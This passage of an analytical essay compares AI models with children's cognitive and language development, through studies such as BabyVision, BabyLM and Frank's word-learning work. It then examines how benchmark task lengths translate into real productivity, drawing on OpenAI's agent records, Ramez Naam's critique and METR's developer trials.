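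So tasks that are hard for children are sometimes hard for models as well, which gives some support to developmental comparisons within a narrow group of tasks. If a model struggles to count toys, one might reasonably guess that it also struggles to rotate them, but that wouldn't justify a guess about its algebra.

### Failing because of the format

A model may fail a child's test because of how it receives the picture, even if its reasoning is fine. If an excellent engineer heard a maze described over the telephone, they would probably fail to say which entrance leads to the centre, but nobody would conclude that they reason like a toddler.

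Chen and colleagues think something like this happened in BabyVision. In their view, models compress an image into something close to a verbal description before reasoning about it, which loses the exact curve of an edge or the point where two lines cross. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini wrote that the cup's line went "to the left" and round the outside. It apparently changed lines at a crossing, and its answer swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

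The Python results support the objection. Kimi K2.6 failed 60.2% of the questions without code and 31.5% of the same questions with it, so code eliminated nearly half of its failures. With code, a model can enlarge part of an image or measure it. However, code can also provide the kind of workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues try to exclude, since a short program can solve a maze by trying every path. The gain therefore shows that the earlier scores understated what the whole system could do, but it doesn't show that the model could already have solved the puzzles if it had seen them more clearly.

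Yiu and colleagues, however, found evidence against the idea that the models only misread the first picture. When told the correct rule in words, the models still failed to apply it to new objects in their weak areas of number, rotation and reflection. Rewording the questions in several ways didn't help either. These results can't rule out a problem with vision, because the models still had to look at the three pictures to choose an answer.

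Chen and colleagues also let image generators answer by drawing on the picture, as a child might. The best got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the mazes. Putting the answer into words was clearly not the only obstacle, though this isn't a clean test of the format because these were different systems answering a slightly different set of questions.

The format of a test also affects the age at which children pass it. Most children pass spoken tests about other people's false beliefs at around four, but children under two appear to pass in some experiments that rely on what they do instead of what they say. The young children in KiVA did worse at the final step without the questions about what had changed and how. Developmental psychologists work hard to find a version of a test that suits the child, and tests of models deserve the same care.

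But the objection doesn't justify giving a model a single age. If the model fails because of the test's format, the test hasn't measured its reasoning, so the age is wrong. If it fails because it lacks the skill, its abilities don't follow the order in which children acquire them, and the age is only meaningful if they do. In either case, an electrician who wants help with a wiring diagram needs to know that the model loses track of the wires.

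### The order of learning during training

The results so far compare finished models. Researchers can also test copies of one model saved at different points in its training, to see whether it gains abilities in a similar order to children.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, did this with Olmo 2 and Pythia, two families of open models whose developers publish such copies. They used a standard test of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. In one story, David puts wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. David comes back for the wine, and the text stops just before the word for where he looks or thinks it is.

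The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places:

log-odds = log₂(p(first place) / p(final place))

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 6% and "fridge" 3%, the log-odds are 1. Any positive number counts as correct in this story, because David doesn't know about the move. In versions where David sees Marta move the wine, zero or a negative number is correct. There were 192 such passages, made from 12 templates.

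Rivière and colleagues also asked simpler questions about the facts, such as where the object was at the end and who moved it. A child needs to follow these facts before working out what David believes. In the largest model tested, the 13-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, accuracy on the facts generally rose earlier than accuracy on beliefs, and rose higher. The smaller models and those with less training never did well on beliefs. The paper also cites a separate study of Olmo 2, which found that the model learned grammar much earlier in training than it succeeded on false beliefs, the same order as in children.

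The resemblance is weaker on closer inspection. The model could often predict where David would look, but it couldn't reliably identify who had put the wine in the garage, and kept favouring Marta. This is the kind of violation counted in the table, since a child who knows why David is mistaken would normally know that David put the wine there.

The word "thinks" also influenced the model too much. When a story ended with "David thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured "garage" even if David had watched the wine go into the fridge. It made the same mistake about Marta, who had moved the wine herself. A plausible reason is that writers often use "thinks" for people who are wrong, so the word is a clue to the answer. The model may have learned several such clues that together produce the right answer in the standard story, without acquiring the general skill that the story tests in children.

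Rivière and colleagues used one set of stories and fairly small models, so their results may not hold for frontier models. Frontier developers rarely publish copies of their models from partway through training, so outsiders usually cannot repeat the study on those models.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) collects evidence of more parallels. Developmental interpretability is the study of how a model's internal mechanisms form during training. One study in the review divides training into a babbling phase, when the model's output is random, followed by phases of learning grammar and then meaning. Another found that a model's internal representations first resembled language features found in young children's brains, and later resembled features found only in adults' brains.

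These parallels vary a lot in strength. The babbling phase is a weak one, because any text generator starts with random output, whereas babies babble partly to practise controlling their voices. The progression from grammar to meaning is more interesting. It may come from language itself, because any learner picks up common short patterns more easily than rare, abstract ones. The review also cites experiments in which models wrote more complex language when told to play an older child. An adult novelist can do the same, so this isn't evidence about development.

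Models do seem to develop in some regular ways of their own. Kendiukhov describes a study of 34 models in which, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict what came next. At the same time, these models formed mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. Other studies suggest that some abilities stay at chance level until a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain value, then improve steadily.

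If this order were reliable, researchers could define a "training age" for models, which would predict their skills better than a child's age does. But models can lose what they have learned. In experiments with artificial data, some learned to work out a task from examples in the prompt, then replaced that method with answers stored in their internal numbers. Developers also choose what a model practises in later training, so a laboratory could quickly improve a model's maze-solving at any training age.

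### What the school levels convey

The school levels vividly convey how quickly models improved between 2019 and 2023. They put GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 in the right order, and few readers would learn as much from three benchmark scores. They also describe some of the models' work fairly, since GPT-2 could produce a few coherent sentences and GPT-4 could write a decent school essay. A grade level is a reasonable shorthand for a model's performance on tasks that schools teach and examine in writing.

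They are much worse for forecasting. School levels, like the scales that Lewis criticises, don't have equal units, so Aschenbrenner's second jump "of the same size" has no definite size. The age scale also has an upper limit. A ten-year-old usually does much better than a five-year-old on an intelligence test, but a forty-year-old doesn't do much better than a twenty-year-old, so early testers stopped counting mental age at about 16. School levels can continue to a doctorate, but a doctorate shows what somebody has studied and doesn't measure general development. So once models pass the level of an adult, a claim that they are now growing faster than any child has no units.

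School levels are also misleading about untested skills, where a mental age should be most useful. In January 2026, an engineering firm might have heard that frontier models were at the level of a doctoral student and asked one to check on a diagram which wire ran to which terminal. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model overall on BabyVision, solved only 13.2% of the puzzles about connecting lines. The firm would have done better to give the task to a ten-year-old, or to begin by briefly testing the model on diagrams whose answers the firm already knew.

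It is safer to compare a model with a stated human baseline on one ability at a time. A description like "about as good as the six-year-olds in this study at these 20 puzzles" is clumsy, but it can be true, and it doesn't imply anything about how the model will do at other tasks.

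## How children and models learn

OpenAI built GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 separately, each with more text and computing power than the last. Aschenbrenner assigns them school levels as if they were one pupil moving up through a school, but a copy of GPT-2 can do no more today than it could in 2019.

### One learner and a line of models

A child's growth curve follows one learner over time, such as a girl who says 50 words at 18 months and 300 at two years. The AI curve joins the results of different systems, built with growing budgets, so it is more like the marathon world record. The men's record has fallen by almost an hour since 1908 because of better shoes, better training and many more competitors, which makes it a poor guide to how quickly any one runner improves.

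A shrinking doubling time across successive models doesn't show that any model learns faster than earlier ones. Developers could get the same curve from models that all learn equally slowly, by giving each new one more text, practice and computing power.

Users also can't expect a model to grow out of its weaknesses. Parents whose three-year-old can't tie her shoelaces mostly just have to wait. A firm whose model misreads wiring diagrams will have the same problem next year unless the developer releases a new version or the firm finds a workaround. A new version may even lose a strength the old one had if the developer changed the training.

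Forecasters also have less evidence about AI than about children. Millions of children have gone through the same stages, so a paediatrician can say roughly what a two-year-old will do at three, and that she will stop getting taller in her teens. There is no earlier line of AI models to compare with today's, and further progress depends on money, chips and ideas.

The AI curve is still good evidence of what developers can build each year. But to compare how children and models learn, researchers have to follow one model through its training, or train copies of one design on different amounts of data.

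### Word learning in 1,841 children

The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2026) did both for vocabulary in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. The data on children came from standard checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. Frank used five datasets, three in American English, one in Norwegian and one in Japanese, with 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Every child had at least three checklists from different ages, because one checklist can't show whether a two-year-old with a large vocabulary learned efficiently from the start or sped up recently.

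Earlier researchers pictured each word as a bucket and each hearing of the word as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. Frank asked whether the drops get bigger as the child gets older, and used two formulas to find out:

ability = baseline + k × log(age / anchor) + log(waking hours)

chance of knowing a word = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The baseline is how efficiently a particular child learns. The middle term is zero at 18 months, the anchor age. Waking hours are a constant, about 365 a month. Each word has its own difficulty, which is low for "ball" and higher for "because". The important number is k, because every hour of experience counts the same if k is 1, while later hours count for more if it is above 1.

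In this model, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds of knowing a word by 2 to the power k. Suppose a child has a 1% chance of knowing "spoon" at 12 months, or odds of 1 to 99. If k is 1, the odds at 24 months are 2 to 99, or about a 2% chance. If k is 5, the chance is 24%. If k is 11, the odds are 2,048 to 99, and the chance is 95%.

Frank's estimates of k ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. When Frank set k to 1, the model fitted far worse and predicted that these words would be learned at ages ranging from 5 months to 21 years. Adults did not talk noticeably more to older children, so an increase in the speech children hear doesn't explain the result.

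Frank also tested the model on 371 Norwegian children with at least six checklists, predicting each child's last checklist from earlier ones. Allowing for acceleration improved predictions for 92% of the children when five earlier checklists were used. But estimating a separate k for each child was no better than using the average k. The method is therefore good at describing how children speed up in general, but much less useful for telling parents how quickly their own child will speed up.

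### The same test on language models

Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. A three-year-old has heard roughly that many words. The models had 124 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

One analysis followed individual models through training and measured how quickly each word's surprisal (its contribution to the pretraining loss) fell. The values of k clustered around 1, which means learning did not accelerate. But unlike children, these models were trained on the same text many times, so Frank also trained 180 models from scratch on 18 amounts of text, ranging from half a million to 24 million words. Those models showed no acceleration either.

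The estimation method doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Frank applied the calculation used for the language models to the children, two of the English datasets still gave typical values of 8 and 10.

Each time the training text doubled, the models' average surprisal fell by about a fifth of the amount that more text could still remove. Doubling from 12 million words to 24 million therefore brought the same proportional gain as doubling from 1 million to 2 million, but took twelve times as many additional words.

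Frank suggests two reasons why children's learning speeds up. Their memory and processing speed improve as they mature, so they take in more of each sentence. They also use words they know to learn others. A child who knows "cup" and sees a cup beside a whisk can guess what "whisk" means the first time she hears it. Ordinary pretraining has no equivalent of a maturing brain, and it is unclear whether it has an equivalent of using known words to learn new ones.

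### How much weight k can bear

The data on children come from parents' reports of the words their child says. Researchers have checked these reports extensively, but the reports also reflect how well a child can pronounce words. The study also compares statistical models and did not change the children's experience to see whether they learned faster.

A steep curve can also appear without bigger drops. If a child learns "spoon" on the 50th useful hearing, and useful hearings come at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of knowing the word is about 1% at the age when the average child has had 35 of them. At twice that age, the chance is over 99%, though every hearing counted the same. In Frank's formulas, a rise that steep needs a k of at least 13. A parent's checklist records only whether the child says a word, while a model's surprisal falls gradually, so part of the contrast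 between 11 and 1 may come from comparing a threshold with a gradual change.

Other evidence suggests that children do get faster at learning words. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank estimated from the transcripts that words learned later needed far fewer hearings. His estimate probably overstates the change a little, because checklists for toddlers include rare words only if toddlers can learn them. It seems safe to conclude that children get better at learning words, but not that k measures how much more valuable experience becomes.

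The result also leaves out in-context learning, at which large models are very good. If a user defines an invented word in a prompt, a frontier model can usually use it correctly in its next sentence, which is better than most toddlers do, though the model usually can't use the word in the next conversation. Frank notes that in-context learning typically emerges only after training on far more text than a child hears. The study therefore compares children with small-scale pretraining and doesn't cover what a frontier model can learn after training.

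### The data gap and BabyLM

Children hear roughly 100,000 to a million words a month, or at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. Developers routinely train even open models on trillions of words. A child hearing a million words a month would need more than 80,000 years to hear one trillion.

The raw ratio of words makes models look like somewhat less efficient learners than they are. Their training text covers dozens of languages and subjects that three-year-olds don't know, such as tax law and organic chemistry. A word count also leaves out what children see and touch, and how people respond when they speak. A more informative comparison would test a model on a particular skill after training it on as many words as a child hears.

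The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, tests how well language models learn grammar from limited text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the organisers' report on the first round, estimated that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as children.

Most of the grammar tests use pairs of sentences such as "The cats on the sofa sleep" and "The cats on the sofa sleeps". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the results. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and their pooled judgments reach 96%.

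That is surprisingly close, but models did much worse on rarer constructions, which matter more to linguists. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is". A learner who moved the first one would say "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Small models were hardly better than chance at forming questions, and increasing their training data from 10 million words to 50 million did not help.

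Linguists care about such cases because of Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little evidence to work out grammar without some inborn knowledge of it. Some researchers have claimed that language models refute this. Bazin and colleagues reply that models trained on about as many words as a child hears haven't yet shown that a learner can manage without inborn grammar, but haven't ruled it out. Wilcox and other BabyLM organisers (2025) are more positive about the first round. They argue that models learned robust generalisations from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. The two views are compatible if one is mostly about common grammar and the other about rare constructions.

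Attempts to make training more like childhood have mostly been disappointing. Bazin and colleagues found that speech addressed to children had no consistent advantage over text such as Wikipedia. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most popular approach was to order the training material, often from easy to hard, but the most effective entries changed the model's design or the way it trained. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, and none that learned by interacting with a teacher model beat the best text-only entries.

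The word limit is also more generous than it sounds, because entrants may train on their text up to ten times. A model given 100 million words can therefore process a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once, though she may remember some. When Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace some of the tests with prompts, they found that robust in-context learning still didn't emerge at this scale.

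Language models are not much help in predicting which words children learn first. *From Exposure to Expectation* (Portillo López, 2026) studied 225 Spanish nouns and found that children learned a noun earlier if adults said it to them more often. After accounting for frequency and word length, surprisal from three language models explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in the age at which children learned the nouns.

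The BabyLM results make the data gap between children and models look smaller for everyday grammar, since models learn most of it from about as many words as a child hears. The gap is still large for rare constructions and for learning from a prompt.

### Learning from what a baby sees and hears

BabyLM entrants mostly train their models on typed text with the words already separated, while babies learn from a continuous stream of sound and from what they see.

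*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) sets a challenge closer to this. Entrants train a model on 863 hours of video from cameras on young children's heads, with the accompanying speech. They may use no other images, text or sound, even to prepare part of the model. The main test checks whether the model can match words and short sentences to pictures, using vocabulary from its training data. Guessing would score 50%.

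The two standard models that Lin and colleagues trained as baselines scored 53.6% and 50.5%. Existing models trained on huge web datasets scored between 79% and 93%.

The problem seems to be that the speech seldom matches the picture. When a father asks "Where did you put your shoe?", the shoe is usually out of sight. Lin and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much better the real pairs of words and images matched than randomly shuffled ones. Captioned photographs scored 0.916 and the babies' video 0.012. Training the same two designs on a similar amount of captioned photographs raised their scores to 66.5% and 61.9%. When the researchers shuffled half the captions among the photographs, the better design still scored 64.6%, but it fell to chance when they shuffled all of them.

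Children learn from this material, so they must be using something the models miss. Lin and colleagues suggest gaze and pointing, which show what a speaker means, and the ability to connect a word with something that happened a minute ago. The models may also have had too little video. At twelve waking hours a day, 863 hours is about ten weeks of a child's life, and a two-year-old has had far more. The captioned photographs show that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show how a model would do with two full years of a child's experience.

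Researchers at Princeton recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days (*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, 2026). In *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), they trained a separate model on the recordings from each of eight of the children.

These models followed the time course of childhood much more closely than BabyLM entries do. Each started with no knowledge of words or sounds and received its own child's speech day by day, in the original order. One part of each model learned to sort the sound into short units, and another learned to predict the next unit. The models learned 36 to 38 of the 39 speech sounds that the team counted in English. On the standard checklist, they reached each stage of vocabulary growth an average of 22 days before or after the child did.

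But much of that agreement came from how the team set up the training. They chose the pace of each model's training from the age at which the child understood 50 words, and timed a change in its learning rate by the age at which the child knew about half the list. The two curves were therefore likely to meet roughly in the middle. The children's curves after 16 months were also projections, because parents stopped reporting comprehension then.

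"Knowing" a word also meant less for the model than for the child. The model had to predict the word's sounds in context, and it had no images, so it couldn't connect "dog" with a dog. This may be why the Princeton models did well while those of Lin and colleagues stayed near chance. Raviv and colleagues also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech.

Going through the speech once was not enough for the models to learn effectively. The model for the child the team studied most closely needed 25 to 30 exposures a day, most of them replays of earlier speech, which the team compares to the way a sleeping brain may replay memories. With 30% of the daily speech, that model learned only 80 of the 649 words on the list, and with 10% it learned none. So the model learned from a realistic amount of speech for a child, but had to process it many more times than the child heard it.

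### Gopnik's view and the mathematics of 2026

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn, thinks children and AI models differ in more than efficiency. In Gopnik's view, children explore the world and work out what causes what, while AI models pass on what people have already found out. On this view, a model is a "cultural technology", like writing, printing and libraries. The term appears in the title of Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*.

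In The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), Gopnik compares AI to the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers promise to make soup from a stone and villagers add the vegetables and meat that make it good. With AI, the villagers are the people who wrote the text, rated the answers and thought of the prompts. Gopnik prefers this tale to that of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and gets out of control, and told the Templeton Foundation that the golem is "not the correct story" about current systems.

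Gopnik's team also compared children and models directly. They showed four-year-olds on-screen machines that lit up for some combinations of blocks and not others (Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). The children had to work out the rule by trying combinations, and the rule could differ between machines. Small children solve problems like this easily, but the models of the time often failed at them. Those models are far too old for the results to be evidence about current ones.

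AI's mathematical results in 2026 are a much harder test of Gopnik's view. In October, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which describes a fast method for a famous logic problem. Computer scientists had based many other results on the assumption that no such method existed. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input, which a system that only passed on what people knew could not have done.

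Gopnik has a good reply: in mathematics, people have already stated the rules and the problem, and a proof can be checked without looking at the world. Models can also combine methods from centuries of written work. *Quanta Magazine* reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches for record elliptic curves used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Credit for OpenAI's September result on the equations of fluid flow is in dispute. *Live Science* reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up a method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. About 10,000 agents worked on that problem for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time, whereas a four-year-old with a box of blocks gets a few minutes.

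The best reply is that human mathematicians also combine old methods to solve problems that other people posed, and nobody says they are just passing on knowledge. Reinforcement learning also involves trying things and finding out what works, which is at least a form of exploration. Models have also succeeded at more than proofs. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments and drew conclusions from them more efficiently than the best of the experts, and much of that work is finding out what causes a result.

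However, the TasteVal tasks required little invention. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested invention more directly. Two models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments while trying to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

It no longer seems right to claim that models only pass on existing knowledge. A narrower claim is more defensible, that children learn about unfamiliar things from a few easy trials of their own and remember what they learned. Researchers could test this by giving four-year-olds and a current frontier model the same new machine and the same number of tries, then checking what each had retained a week later without notes.

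## From test scores to effects in the world

Employers usually care more about what will change once people use a model than about how it learned. People often infer how much work a model will take over from the length of the tasks it can complete. For example, if an agent can do programming tasks that take a person four hours, a company might expect to hand over its four-hour tasks and save most of that time.

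That works only if the company's tasks resemble the test tasks, the agent succeeds often enough, people can check its work with little effort, and nothing else is delaying the work.

### What has to be true

Test tasks usually give the model everything it needs. OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, is closer to office work than most benchmarks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations, and expert graders compared the models' work with people's without knowing which was which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the humans. But models did best on one-off jobs with a full brief and a dataset, and less well in occupations where people build connections slowly or have to guess what a client really wants. Newer models are surely better at both kinds of work, but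 the difference still matters because, as Lee points out, it may not be clear in a real workplace what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did it well.

Reliability and checking are best considered together. Suppose a person gives a task to an agent, checks the result, and does the whole task themselves if the agent has failed. Then, on average:

time saved = p × H − c

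Here H is the time the person would have needed, p is the agent's chance of success, and c is the time the person spends writing instructions and checking. On a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, p × H is 83 minutes. If instructions and checking take 20 minutes, the person saves about an hour on average, even though the agent fails more often than not. If they take 90 minutes, the person loses 7 minutes. On a 15-minute task with an 80% chance of success and 5 minutes of checking, the person saves only 7 minutes. So whether an agent is worth using depends on the length of the task and the time spent on instructions and checking, as well as the success rate.

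The formula optimistically assumes that the person notices every failure. A program's automatic tests catch only some failures. For a March 2026 note, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR asked the maintainers of several software projects to review code that had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of it.

Even in mathematics, AI-generated results need a lot of checking. OpenAI released a large set of them on October 6, 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A computer can check a fully formal proof, but a person still has to check work that isn't fully formal.

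The last condition is that the task was what limited the result. If programming takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Even instant programming would only double the speed. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) gives the example of the American project to build the atomic bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. A share of the budget isn't a perfect guide to what intelligence can change, because cleverer physicists might have found a cheaper way to make the material, though they would still have needed the plants.

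### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI has unusually good data on these conditions in practice, because its researchers give agents real work all day. In November 2026, the company estimated that the share of tasks agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Averages over all research work hide large differences between kinds of task. The table combines figures for August to October from OpenAI and TechRadar. "Inference and serving" means the software that runs a finished model for its users.

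| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Communication tasks | 69% |
| Analysis tasks | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The human completion times for these tasks are estimates, not measurements. According to OpenAI's September report on the same subject, an AI classifier examined the agents' sessions, estimated how long a human would have taken, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It used an updated method in November, so these details may have changed.

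Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the agents' measured success rate, because it favours tasks with clear answers, at which they do better. The strict rule about help lowers it. In the September data, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A count of unassisted successes therefore misses many cases in which a researcher gave a hint and still saved several hours.

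EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. This could have a large effect on the average success rate. In a hypothetical case, agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and never improve. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks in March and three fifths in October, and serving code makes up the rest, the average still rises from 36% to 57% because people have learned which tasks to give the agents.

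OpenAI's September report, however, found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work as the year went on. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the agents improved by more than the figures suggest. Giving the March and October models the same sample of old tasks could settle this. Until somebody does, the doubling from 23% to 46% is best read as a change in how well people and agents work together, which an employer may care about more than the model alone.

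The agents' activity has grown far more than their success rate. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. According to The Rundown AI, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October. (Running time includes failed work, and part of the rise in cost may come from more expensive models.)

Researchers' daily work also shows signs of an effect. Each researcher now runs more experiments, though they also have more computing power. Several teams held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell and one team stopped holding them. Agents also cut the time needed to test experimental tools from several days to one.

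The effect on the final product is much harder to see. OpenAI's internal index of model capability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's index of models from many developers has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, so even this small difference may not be real.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this answer means that a team of 60 with agents can do as much as a team of 100 without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the trade was hypothetical, and people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

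### Naam's 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such data discredit the famous charts of AI progress. Naam estimates that agents doing real work succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about 9 minutes long at Google. The OpenAI estimate uses success rates that Naam raised to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

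To work out what benchmarks would predict, Naam uses a rule of thumb that METR's 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The resulting estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, which works out at roughly six to nine hours. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes explosive, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart predicted.

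OpenAI's published figures support the central point. Agents succeeded at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, which rules out 80% success on tasks of this kind lasting six or nine hours. Google published less, and its chart covers only one period, so it cannot show growth. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its model of that name, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research with people still involved, but was not significantly accelerating the whole process. That fits Naam's view, although bottlenecks unrelated to task length could also explain the lack of significant acceleration.

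Naam's claim about slow growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold. METR's formula can be fitted to OpenAI's four success rates by taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two time bands. The results are rough:

| Horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is very fast but slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. At 80% success, it barely changed, because the agents' large gains on tasks lasting hours flattened the curve as well as raising it. These estimates are rough. Two bands are barely enough to draw the curve, and 16 minutes is far outside both. The match with Naam's October figure is also partly luck, because Naam adjusted the success rates first.

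One reply to Naam is that the two kinds of data are based on different people. METR times professionals who are new to the project, while a researcher at OpenAI may finish a task quickly because they work on that code every day. Naam accepts that this could explain a tenfold gap, but not a 33-fold or 41-fold one.

If the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code applied here, the gap would shrink to between 2 and 8 times, or a delay of about three to eleven months at METR's latest growth rate. But the correction depends on whose working time OpenAI's classifier estimated, and OpenAI's September report specifies only "a human". If the estimates were for a competent outsider, they are already comparable with METR's times, and most of the gap remains.

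An 80% success rate is also hard to reach on real task records because researchers ask for things that turn out to be impossible, change their minds, or give up on a session for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. If one request in eight cannot be done, an agent has to succeed at 91% of the others to average 80%. The classifier's mistakes have a similar effect. If it got one outcome in ten wrong, an agent that always succeeded would appear to succeed only 90% of the time. Naam tried to correct for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for tool errors, and found that the conclusions hardly changed. Some of that correction is guesswork, and the people in METR's tests also failed often, so it would help to know how often OpenAI's researchers succeed at their own tasks on the first attempt.

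Agents can also be useful below the 80% threshold. By the formula for time saved, a researcher can save an hour by using an agent that usually fails at a three-hour task, as long as the failures are easy to spot. An 80% threshold makes more sense for work that nobody will check, though some of that work needs a much higher one.

Naam is right that nobody should treat a benchmark horizon of several hours as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. But calling the charts "wrong" goes too far, because METR has always presented them as measurements on its own tasks. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even if their absolute figures were off by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead to agents capable of days or weeks of software work within a decade. If real tasks follow the same trend with a delay, forecasts of effects need a later date. If they follow a slower trend, as the OpenAI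 data hint, the forecasts will be off by more each year. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't show which is true.

### METR's trials with software developers

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect more directly than task records can. Researchers randomly choose which tasks people may do with AI, so the tasks done with and without it should be equally hard on average.

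METR ran such a trial in early 2025 and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

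The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

At the time, METR's best time horizon was about an hour, so someone looking only at the benchmark would probably have expected AI to help at least somewhat. But the developers knew their projects extremely well, which made them fast without AI, and the projects had high standards that no one had fully written down. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI suggested. They had to read the rest before rejecting it, and often had to clean up what they kept. In the formula, H was small, p was lower than on a benchmark, and c was large.

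Sixteen developers are a small sample, and METR did not suggest that AI slowed everyone down. A beginner, or someone starting a new project, might have had a very different result. The developers may also have needed more practice with Cursor. In the workshop *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, METR researcher Joel Becker (2025) discusses how familiar they were with the tool and the possibility of a J-curve, in which people get slower while they learn a new tool and faster later.

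METR started a follow-up trial later in 2025 and reported its results in February 2026. Developers who had been in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals are consistent with no effect. Even so, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models probably speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was likely larger than the raw data show.

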